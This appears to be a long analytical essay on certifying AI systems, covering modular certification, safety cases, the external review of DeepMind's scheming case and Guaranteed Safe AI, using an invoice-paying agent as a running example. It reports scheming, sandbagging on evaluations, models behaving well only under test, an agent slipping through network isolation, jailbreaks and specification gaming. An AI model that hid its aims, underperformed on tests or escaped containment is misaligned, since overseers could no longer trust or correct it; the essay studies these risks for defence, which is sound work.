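Aircraft makers would save a lot of money if they could buy components with their own safety certificates and combine the certificates. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) examined whether this could work for software. At the time, manufacturers were moving from a separate computer for each function to shared computers, and regulators had no established way to certify software components apart from a particular aircraft.

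Rushby's explanation is that engineers define the interfaces between components for normal operation, whereas much of certification concerns what happens when something breaks. His example is Concorde's tyres. They normally interact with the rest of the aircraft mechanically, as it rolls along the runway, and through the heat they give off after the undercarriage retracts. A manufacturer can specify their strength, durability and wet grip from these interactions. But a tyre that disintegrates can send fragments through the fuel tanks in the wings, and this hazard does not pass through the normal interface. It might not exist on another aircraft with the same tyres, so engineers can find it only by examining the tyre and the aircraft together.

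Rushby concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible, and the agent's false summary illustrates a similar problem. The company had secured the connection between the model and the bank, but the summary bypassed that interface and caused harm through the manager who read it.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Rushby thinks a narrower version can work for software components that share a computer, using a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. An engineer proves that one component delivers a property provided its environment behaves as assumed, and then checks that the environment does behave that way. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) expresses the basic claim as a triple:

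> ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩

It means that whenever component M operates in an environment that satisfies assumption A, property P holds. The simplest rule combines two such claims:

> If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

The symbol ∥ means that the components run together, and "true" is an assumption that always holds. In words, if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ always makes A hold, then the two together always satisfy P.

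For the invoice agent, let M₁ be the payment gate and M₂ the database that stores the supplier list. Let P be the property that every payment goes to a supplier whom finance staff have approved, and A the assumption that every entry on the list came from finance staff. The assessor's review of the gate establishes ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩. Someone still has to establish ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, for instance by checking who can write to the database. A certificate for the gate alone doesn't cover this second claim, and nothing in the certification process ensures that anyone establishes it.

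An assessor could state precisely what a component requires of its environment. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a weakest assumption, which describes all the environments in which a component is certain to keep its property. The guarantee applies to a customer if and only if their environment satisfies this assumption. However, the calculation considers only actions that the engineer included in the interface model. For example, a model of Concorde's tyres that included only weight and heat would produce a weakest assumption that omitted fuel tanks.

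The rule needs more care when each component relies on the other. Suppose a company uses two checkers to stop bad invoices, and each copies the other's verdict. Each meets the guarantee that it never approves a bad invoice as long as the other never does. Yet both can approve the same bad invoice at the same moment without violating either guarantee.

In a talk the following year, *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2002) showed how engineers can repair the rule by introducing time. If each checker copies the verdict the other gave one step earlier, and both start correctly, neither can be the first to approve a bad invoice, so neither ever does. Rushby used a version of this rule by the computer scientist Kenneth McMillan and, for the case of two components, checked its soundness with a proof tool.

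### Components that fail

Assume-guarantee reasoning was developed to show that components work together correctly. Certification also requires showing that they stay safe when some of them malfunction, so Rushby extends the method with separate assumptions and guarantees for normal and abnormal operation.

The payment gate's normal assumption might be that the database returns the current supplier list, and its normal guarantee might be that it pays approved suppliers. The abnormal assumption might be that the database doesn't respond, and the matching guarantee might be that the gate pays nobody and alerts the finance team. An engineer who considered only normal operation might let the gate fall back on last month's list, which could still contain a supplier the company has since removed for fraud.

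In the best case, a component stays safe without any assumptions about its neighbours, even if they behave as though they were malicious. The payment gate needs no assumptions about the language model, but it does need some about the database. Rushby expects many aircraft functions to need at least a few assumptions. The software for a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing, may have to assume that the engine remains under control.

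Rushby's talk identifies three ways one software component can endanger another. It can supply bad data, such as a corrupted supplier list, or bad commands. It can interfere outside the agreed interface, for example by using up all the memory on a machine that the model's software shares with the gate. Or it can lose control of the equipment or process it is responsible for, when the other component needs that control to function.

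The architecture has to keep components apart to prevent interference outside the interface, because a failed component may not stay within its own memory. Rushby calls this partitioning. Older aircraft achieved it with separate computers, while shared systems need a communication network that enforces it, and assessors have to certify that network too.

For the remaining dangers, engineers must show that each component performs its function safely under every combination of faults within stated limits, and that failures do not spread in what Rushby calls a domino effect. He ranks guarantees by level, with 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for worse conditions. If a component's own faults are no worse than level i, and every component it interacts with delivers a guarantee at level i or better, the component must also deliver one at level i or better.

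The invoice agent could easily break this rule. Suppose the database goes down briefly and the gate correctly refuses to pay. If the model then resubmits every invoice once a second, the gate passes each lookup to the database, and the load keeps it from recovering. The gate's safe response to a minor fault has led to a long outage, and suppliers go unpaid.

All these proofs depend on stated limits on the faults, so something has to detect when actual faults exceed those limits. Learned components are as fallible at detecting this as they are at guarding. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driver-assistance system designed only for good weather. If the system relies on computer vision to recognise fog, it will sometimes be wrong about whether it may operate.

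The company can monitor some of its assumptions with ordinary software. A nightly script can compare changes to the supplier list with the accounts of finance staff, and another can search for stored card details. It is much harder to check whether a manager reads an invoice before approving it.

### Harm without an attacker

Even if every assumption holds, the threat model may omit a serious route to harm. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for Trail of Bits, Khlaaf argues that security threat modelling is the wrong tool for finding harms that an AI system itself causes. She draws on the classical distinction between security and safety. Threat modelling protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system's information, but the system can harm someone even when all three are intact.

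A system can do harm while working as intended. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that is required to move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet this requirement every time and still force other drivers to brake hard. She therefore adds a safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

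Suppose the company tells the invoice agent to prioritize suppliers that offer a discount for early payment. Large suppliers offer the discount and get their money in days. A small joinery firm that cannot afford to offer one waits two months and misses its payroll. Every payment is legitimate and within the limits, and there is no attacker. An analyst who asked only how someone might attack the payment system would probably miss this harm.

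Khlaaf also criticises the scoring methods that some AI developers have borrowed from security. These methods rank individual vulnerabilities by severity and likelihood, and researchers have found the scores subjective. She recommends assessing hazards across the whole system and for a defined range of uses. She argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its safety in the abstract. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements and have no standard assessment for a generic vehicle in every setting.

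A defender of threat modelling can reply that an analyst is free to redraw the system boundary. If the boundary encloses only the payment gate, harmful output from the language model is an outside threat, and the proof for the gate covers all such output. Threat models also need not assume a human attacker. The Common Criteria include accidents and honest mistakes as threats, and the five-plane architecture's list of threats includes agents that find ways around approval rules. An analyst could also add the joinery firm's cash flow to the list of things to protect.

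This reply rebuts the claim that threat models can only describe attacks from outside the product, but it explains less well how an analyst would discover the harm. The analyst has to think of the joinery firm before adding its cash flow to the list, and questions about attackers and company assets don't bring the firm to mind. Moving the boundary doesn't help with the discount rule, because the company's own policy causes the harm.

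Khlaaf accepts that a threat can be a type of hazard and that threat modelling can form part of a larger safety assessment. The practical disagreement is then mostly about order, and she seems right that analysts should first ask who could suffer harm and how, and then use threat modelling for the hazards that an adversary could exploit. This order makes omissions less likely, but it cannot guarantee a complete list of hazards. The National Academies note that many machine-learning systems will operate in "open worlds", where they meet new kinds of objects and events even within their intended domain.

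### How much the gaps can matter

The following figures are invented. Suppose a company's yearly risk of a serious loss from its agent is 5% from threats that the certificate covers and 1% from threats that it excludes. A new architecture cuts the covered risk from 5% to 0.1%, a fiftyfold improvement, as long as its assumptions hold. There is a 2% chance that they fail, in which case the covered risk returns to 5%. The covered risk is then

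> 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.198%.

| Source of yearly risk | Without the architecture | With it, if assumptions always hold | With it, if assumptions fail 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered threats | 5% | 0.1% | 0.198% |
| Excluded threats | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Total** | **6%** | **1.1%** | **about 1.2%** |

The total risk falls by a factor of five, so the architecture is well worth having. But a buyer who applied the certificate's fiftyfold reduction to the whole system would expect a risk of 0.12%, a tenth of the actual risk. Excluded threats made up a sixth of the original risk and now make up 83% of what remains.

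On these figures, the company would lower the total more by halving the excluded risk than by perfecting the architecture. Making the architecture flawless and its assumptions certain would lower the total only to 1%. Halving the excluded risk, with the architecture and assumptions unchanged, would lower it to about 0.7%.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why very low risk estimates deserve this kind of scrutiny. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability given that the argument is sound. If the argument is far more likely to be flawed than the disaster is calculated to be, the estimate is suspect. In the example, the assumptions are twenty times as likely to fail as a covered loss is to occur when they hold, and just over half of the remaining covered risk comes from that failure.

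The example simplifies in several ways:

- It treats every serious loss as equally bad and adds the two risks together, although both kinds of loss could happen in the same year. If the risks are independent, the original total is 5.95%, not 6%.
- It assumes that the assumptions either hold all year or fail all year, and that a failure restores exactly the old risk. Attackers look for failed assumptions. If a failure raised the covered risk to 50%, the total would be about 2.1% and the improvement less than threefold.
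- It leaves the excluded risk at 1% after the change. Fraudsters who can no longer redirect payments might turn to false summaries, or staff might check less because they trust the certificate.
- It treats the 1% as known. In practice this is likely to be the least reliable figure, because the assessor did not examine the excluded threats.

The result depends heavily on the size of the excluded risk. If it were only 0.05%, the total would fall from 5.05% to about 0.25%, a twentyfold improvement, and exclusions would make up only a fifth of the remaining risk.

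### The case for certifying components

A company that sells the payment gate to two hundred customers can pay for one thorough review of its code. Each customer then only has to show that its own supplier list, credentials and staff procedures satisfy the review's assumptions. Rushby describes the same benefit for aviation, where a supplier could develop the argument for a component once and an aircraft maker could choose between suppliers without starting again each time. This approach saves money only if the argument for combining the parts costs less than an assessment of the whole, and the approach has to be just as safe.

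Even then, a certificate can be reused only within limits. The version Rushby considers workable certifies software for its function in a given aircraft, with assumptions only about the other software. The gate's certificate would also be valid for a customer whose finance staff control the supplier list, but not for one whose suppliers update their own bank details through a website.

Smaller claims are also easier to establish, as with the gate's code, and establishing them lets people concentrate on the rest. Bhargavan cites HACL*, a cryptographic library with 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the connecting code. A reviewer who knows this can start with the connecting code, which is less than 1% of the lines.

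The separation between components that Rushby requires is itself a property of the architecture. A separate certificate for the gate has little value unless an assessor has shown that a failing model cannot interfere with the gate's memory or credentials.

Written assumptions also make it clearer who is responsible for what. If the gate sends €12,000 to a supplier, its vendor has broken a certified promise, but if an IT administrator gives the agent a company card, the customer has broken an assumption. When Rushby wrote, committees in the United States and Europe had begun work on how to transfer certification credit among aircraft makers, software suppliers, operators and regulators. Each would need to know which part of the argument it was responsible for. Responsibility for harms outside the certificate, such as the joinery firm's missed payroll, is harder to assign because the vendor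 has made no promise about them. The company that runs the agent therefore has to appoint someone to look for them.

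## Claims about overall safety: safety cases and proofs over a world model

Certifying that the invoice agent is acceptably safe, and not only that its payment gate works, requires showing that the assumptions hold in use and that the threat model covers every serious route to harm. The company's certificate leaves both questions open. AI researchers have proposed two ways to support a claim of overall safety. One is a safety case, a method from older industries such as nuclear power, in which the developer argues from evidence that the risk in a given setting is low enough. The other is Guaranteed Safe AI, a more ambitious research agenda that would replace much of that argument with a mathematical proof about a model of the world.

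### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. It illustrates these parts with an imaginary trillion-parameter language model that anyone with a free online account can use.

| Part | What the developer provides | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The safety requirements | Less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths |
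| Arguments | Claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives | The model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities |
| Evidence | Support for each claim | Capability tests, expert consultation, reports from outside attackers, forecasts of later improvements |
| Scope | A description of the system and the conditions under which the argument holds | How the developer trained the model, who can use it, what monitors it, and how much it may improve before the case expires |

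The conclusion of a safety case has to be about an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough." Buhl and colleagues contrast this with claims about a product, such as that its design follows a standard, and claims about a process, such as that the developer used the best available tests. The invoice certificate is a product claim. It could serve as evidence in a safety case, but the company would also have to argue that the gate's limits keep its losses tolerable. Reviewers start by presuming that the system is unsafe, so a missing argument counts against the developer.

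The numerical target in the illustration is very demanding. Nobody can observe a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million directly, so nearly everything depends on the argument, and Ord and colleagues' warning about flawed arguments applies with full force. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw. Even if the risk were zero whenever the argument is sound, the developer would miss the target unless the yearly risk given a flaw were below 1 in 100,000:

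> 0.01 × 0.00001 = 0.0000001.

The developer therefore needs some reason to expect safety that would survive the failure of the main argument.

Safety cases spread after a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not make companies think about the safety of the whole system. It is hard to measure whether safety cases do better. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics of safety cases say that writing and reviewing an adequate one is so difficult that the document can create false confidence.

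### Assessing subsystems and their interactions

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a six-step procedure. The procedure applies to a "macrosystem", which consists of the AI models and the ordinary software and people needed to operate the models and keep them safe. For the invoice agent, the steps might go as follows.

1. **Define the macrosystem and the decision.** The company lists the language model, the payment gate, the supplier database, the finance staff and the manager who approves large invoices. It states that it wants to run the agent for a year.
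2. **Specify unacceptable outcomes.** The company replaces "no serious harm" with concrete events, such as losing more than €50,000 or leaking its price list.
3. **Justify assumptions about the setting.** It collects evidence that only finance staff can edit the supplier list.
4. **Divide the macrosystem into subsystems.** The model and the gate might form one, and the approval procedure another.
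5. **Assess each subsystem.** The company looks for ways in which each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and argues that the probability is acceptably low.
6. **Assess the whole.** It then looks for interactions between subsystems that could cause an unacceptable outcome.

The false summary that cost the company €14,000 would belong to step 6, because the loss depended on both the model and the manager. The macrosystem includes people, so the company can't treat the manager as part of the environment and stop its analysis at the gate.

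Step 6 can grow very large. Ten subsystems have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so in practice the analyst has to choose which interactions to examine. It is easy to miss a dangerous one, as Rushby's example of the Concorde tyre shows.

Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over a deployment. If a developer lists 20 routes to catastrophe and bounds the probability of each, it can add the bounds to get an upper bound on the probability that any of them occurs, whether or not they are independent. To keep the total within 0.1%, the 20 bounds must average no more than 1 in 20,000. The total excludes any route missing from the list, however likely that route is.

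For the individual claims, Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.
- **Control:** the system might be capable of it, but the restrictions around it prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could do it but reliably behaves as intended.
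- **Deference:** an AI adviser judges the system safe, and there is good reason to trust that adviser at least as much as a human expert.

They expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. Moving down it also makes the conclusion depend more on the setting in which the system runs. If a company switches off its monitoring, a control argument fails at once, but a sound inability argument still holds. The payment gate supports a control argument, as do most of the architectures assessors could certify.

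These two papers shaped much of current practice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report uses both to define safety cases, and that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute built their templates on Clymer and colleagues' framework. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also included safety cases in their policies for managing risks from advanced models.

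### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The argument had two premises. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it operates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to tests, lacked at least one of the two. With H for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument is

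> H requires S and A; the model lacks S or lacks A; therefore no H.

This argument is valid. It also appears to offer some redundancy, because the conclusion follows even if the tests were wrong about one of the two abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by six external reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety arguments that Bloomfield had developed with Rushby. Each first read the case alone to avoid groupthink. The team then checked its scope and logic, sketched a model of the system, and worked out four routes by which an internally deployed model could cause severe harm. They recorded reasons to doubt each step, assessed how strongly the tests supported the claims, and wrote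 three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the original. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, because its developers would naturally look for evidence that it was safe.

Much of what they found missing concerned the description of the system and its surroundings.

| Part of the claim | What DeepMind's paper stated | What the reviewers could not determine |
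|---|---|---|
| System | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whether this meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory, guardrails and supporting software |
| Environment | Internal deployment | Which teams would use the model, for what, and under what oversight |
| Property | No severe harm | How much harm counts as severe |
| Threats | Scheming | Whether scheming combined with human misuse, or harm from mistakes, was included |
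| Purpose | Not clear | Whether the case informed a decision to deploy the model or was a research exercise |

A reader cannot tell what the safety case concludes without knowing what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment". The term could cover a few researchers who use the model to draft experiments and check everything it writes, or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Gmail. An agent with tools and memory that edits Chrome's code has far more opportunity to do damage than a chatbot in a research team, so a sensible reviewer would demand much stronger evidence for it. Tests that justify the narrow conclusion might therefore fall well short of justifying the broad one.

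How long the claim would hold was uncertain too. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, so the developer is likely to keep improving them. Barrett and colleagues therefore wanted the safety case to specify which observations would invalidate it.

The reviewers also disputed the premise about stealth, which DeepMind's researchers had supported by claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They gave two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

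The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks because the loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The reviewers had adopted their own definition of severe harm because DeepMind had not given one. CrowdStrike clearly meets the threshold. Although DeepMind could reply that both events were accidents and its argument concerned deliberate sabotage, a saboteur could submit a change that looks like an ordinary mistake, and the CrowdStrike update shows how much damage one accepted change can do.

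If severe harm does not require exceptional stealth, poor results on the stealth tests no longer support the conclusion, and the case then depends entirely on the model's lack of situational awareness. The reviewers judged the awareness tests to be moderate evidence that current models do not reliably show the tested behaviours, but only weak evidence that they lack the awareness that would matter in deployment. They judged the stealth tests similarly. DeepMind had also not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

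The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the descriptions they found missing may exist inside the company. They also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether it had supported one. They praised DeepMind for publishing a case that was unusually explicit about its structure and weak points, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. Their complaint about scope is the hardest to dismiss because it does not depend on how anyone weighs the test results.

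### Assurance from design to retirement

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. Engineers in other industries begin a safety case when they begin the design, and maintain it until the system is retired. They define the system and its context, identify hazards, and change the design to address them. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and flight tests are only part of the argument that they are safe. Much of the AI literature, including Clymer and colleagues' paper, instead focuses on the decision to deploy. Developers then tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong with it.

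This criticism is partly about why safety cases are used at all. AI researchers often recommend them because they have worked in aviation or nuclear power, but that is a weak reason if the AI version omits the practices that made them work. Feakins and colleagues also found construction errors, such as a claim about cyberattacks backed by evidence with no argument for why that evidence was sufficient.

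A developer could answer that the comparison with aircraft has limits. An engineer who thickens a turbine blade can calculate much of the effect, but nobody can calculate how a change in training data will alter a large model's behaviour. The safety argument will probably have to rely more on testing the finished model than it does in aviation. Developers still have strong reasons to record why they chose a training method, which hazards they considered, and what they changed. Barrett and colleagues independently reached a similar view. One of their counter-cases holds that product tests cannot justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about the organisation and its processes.

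The two groups differ more over adversarial review. Clymer and colleagues suggested that outside experts write a "risk case" against each safety case, so that regulators hear both sides. Feakins and colleagues object that the idea's originators meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. The three counter-cases in the DeepMind review revealed further weaknesses, such as the possibility that human reviewers may not keep up with the volume of an AI system's output, which lends some support to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion.

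### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed moving the requirement to an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which models act against their developers' intentions.

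The proposal answers part of Feakins and colleagues' objection, because a developer would have to argue for safety while it can still change the training. But training changes the model, so a case written at the start of a run, unlike a deployment case, has to cover a system that does not yet exist. The developer could limit how far the model may change before someone reviews the case again, much as the illustration by Buhl and colleagues allows a fixed margin for improvement.

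A training run is easier to scope because the developer controls most of the environment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it has introduced safety cases and considers it responsible to conduct frontier training without live internet access. Virtual machines and network barriers separate the models from the outside world, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to get out.

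A safety case that assumes such isolation needs evidence for it. The week before the September proposal, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A safety case that assumed isolation would have been wrong then, regardless of its reasoning about the model. OpenAI draws a similar lesson from a July cybersecurity evaluation in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and it now combines isolation with monitoring and other safeguards.

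In his commentary on the proposal, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure that even full implementation would be enough, but thought it would be far better than existing practice. How well the proposal works will depend largely on who reviews the safety cases. In its November post, OpenAI names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board as reviewers, while Buhl and colleagues envisage an independent third party.

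### How Guaranteed Safe AI works

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) doubt that testing can ever justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safety precautions within a day. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. The paper proposes that developers give a system a quantitative guarantee, produced from three components.

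The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. For the invoice agent, it would describe what happens after a payment or a message to the manager, including how suppliers and staff might respond. The *safety specification* defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. For example, it might require that the company never pay for goods it has not received. The *verifier* checks the system against the specification and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

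A world model is necessary because most harms occur outside the system. Without one, a verifier can check only how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, such as whether the gate ever sends €12,000, and not the consequences of a persuasive but false email.

Since nobody knows exactly how the world works, the model can contain a set of possible environments. Call the set W, the specification φ, and the maximum tolerated probability of failure ε. A guarantee across the whole set then has the form

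> for every environment w in W, Pr(the system violates φ in w) ≤ ε.

The bound has to hold in the worst environment in the set, not just on average. This is useful for modelling human behaviour, which is hard to predict. The modeller can include every level of care the manager might take with invoices, from checking each figure to approving everything unread, and require the proof to hold for all of them, without estimating how often the manager reads an invoice properly. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a distribution over world models, which would give more plausible environments more weight.

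The guarantee concerns environments in W, and the company operates in only one environment, which may not be among them. If δ is the probability that it is not, then

> Pr(the system violates φ in reality) ≤ ε + δ.

This calculation is the same type as the one for the invoice certificate, but here the modeller can reduce δ by adding environments to W. The proof must then cover each added environment, so ε may rise.

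Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the modeller includes only careful managers and proves a bound of 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the real manager is not careful. The overall bound is then 5.01%. A model that also includes careless managers might yield a proved bound of only 0.5%. If there is a 1% chance that reality falls outside that model, the overall bound is 1.5%. The second proof therefore gives the company a much better guarantee, even though its proved bound is fifty times higher.

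The company might have to change the architecture to achieve the second bound. If managers may approve any payment, no one can prove that the company avoids paying for undelivered goods unless something else checks for delivery. The company could make the gate compare each payment with the warehouse's barcode records, and then prove that the manager cannot override this check. Through this analysis, the company would have found a missing safeguard that the original certificate did not require.

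Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by strength. The weakest option for the world model is to have none, which leaves assumptions hidden in the training data. Learned simulators are stronger, followed by expert-audited models and then models verified against the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete formal account of what people want. Most forms of testing rank low as verifiers. A strong guarantee requires at least a verifier that can calculate, after a finite amount of checking, how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined.

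### Objections to the world model

The most obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and illustrate this with a simple calculation. Suppose someone has proved that a system is safe within the model for n steps, and the model has at most probability e of being wrong at each step. Then the system satisfies the specification in reality with probability at least

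> (1 − e)ⁿ.

Suppose an agent processes 5,000 invoices a year, and the chance of an error in the world model, e, is 1 in 10,000 per invoice. Even with a perfect proof, the lower bound on the probability of a year without a violation is only 61%. Raising it to 99% would require e to be about 1 in 500,000. The formula makes this uncertainty explicit, but someone must still justify the value of e, and data from ordinary conditions may be a poor guide to unusual ones. The bound is conservative because an error in the model need not lead to a violation.

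Dalrymple and colleagues' second reply is that an AI system could take control from humans only if it could plan reliably in the real world, and that a world predictable enough for such planning should be predictable enough for an adequate world model. This inference seems weak, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every harmful course of events that the specification forbids. The AI system's predictive knowledge might also be spread across billions of weights in a form that no human can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, particularly for human behaviour. Allowing the modelled people to take any action within a given set avoids the need to predict them, but it weakens the bound or makes the proof harder.

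Their most persuasive reply is that the objection applies to every approach, because any claim that an AI system is safe depends on beliefs about the world that may be false. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This answers anyone who thinks testing avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that a sufficiently accurate model exists for a general-purpose system. The framework requires the model to include all potential future effects relevant to the specification.

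### Harms that are hard to specify

Even a perfect model of the world would not specify what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on obscure facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this would need a reliable way to read beliefs from the chatbot's internals.

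A system that optimises for a measurable substitute may satisfy it while defeating its purpose, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the company specified that no supplier may wait longer than 30 days for payment, an agent could comply by rejecting a small firm's invoice on day 29 and asking it to submit a new one. Learning the specification from human choices does not reliably solve the problem, because different sets of preferences can explain the same choices even with unlimited data.

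Dalrymple and colleagues offer several partial solutions. A developer can choose a conservative rule that forbids some harmless actions as well as the harmful ones. Engineers can sometimes specify safety for a whole system even when its parts are hard to specify. For example, they can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian without defining mathematically what a pedestrian looks like. AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results.

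They also argue that most approaches to AI safety need some formal objective, so the difficulty is not specific to theirs. Safety cases depend less on a formal objective. "An event with 1,000 or more deaths" is clear enough for a written argument, even if nobody can express every possible cause in logic. Human reviewers can also object to a harm the author forgot, such as the joinery firm's missed payroll, whereas a verifier checks only the specification it receives.

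For the near term, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend tasks with simple specifications, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That could be very valuable. It is also the same kind of architectural claim that the invoice company makes about payments, with a list of pathogens instead of suppliers, and it does not protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

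### Between the proof and the physical machine

A proof about software also assumes that the hardware behaves as described. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of their hardware. One proposal is to build systems from simple verified parts, such as sensors, memory and processors, each with a proof based on physics and a mechanism guaranteed to reveal tampering. Guarantees about larger systems would then follow from the guarantees about their parts.

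Dalrymple and colleagues point out that physics alone would not be enough for a world model. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on the state of human cells, which scientists have to learn from observation. Connecting physical laws to an everyday event would also take an immense amount of calculation. For social systems, Dalrymple and colleagues accept weaker models and suggest combining them with stronger ones for the engineered parts. The overall guarantee then depends heavily on the weaker models wherever the specified harm happens through people, such as a manager who reads a false summary.

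### ARIA's change of direction

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to testing these ideas through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed and first directed. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that advanced AI could work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", which would check each output against a specification before letting it through.

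ARIA has since narrowed that aim. It stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, though existing projects continued. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, gives as a further reason that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

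The current plan dates from May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026), who succeeded Dalrymple as director, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents write and verify software, hardware designs and control systems. The first application is cybersecurity. In a funding call that closed on 1 July, the programme sought teams to build verified security-critical components and teams to attack them. It is due to end in late 2027.

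This narrower work has good precedents. In HACMS, a US military research programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But the guarantee now covers something different. A proof that an AI-written firewall blocks forbidden traffic supports a claim about the firewall, but it is little evidence that the AI that wrote it or the organisation that uses it is safe. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to richer systems, including controllers with neural networks, and lists how quickly this can happen as an open question. According to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), Dalrymple himself warned in January that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time, and recommended work to control and limit the damage.

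ARIA says it changed its plan because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of adoption, so the change is not evidence that the mathematics fails. As a result, ARIA's programme, the most prominent in the field, is no longer set up to demonstrate an overall safety guarantee for a powerful general-purpose AI system.

### Where the limits of scope go

Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that translates programs from one language to another and proves that the translation is correct and free of certain security flaws. The world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a threat model that says what an attacker can and cannot do. The threat model's exclusions still apply, now as assumptions of the proof. If the threat model leaves out an attacker with physical access to the machine, the proof does not cover attacks that require such access.

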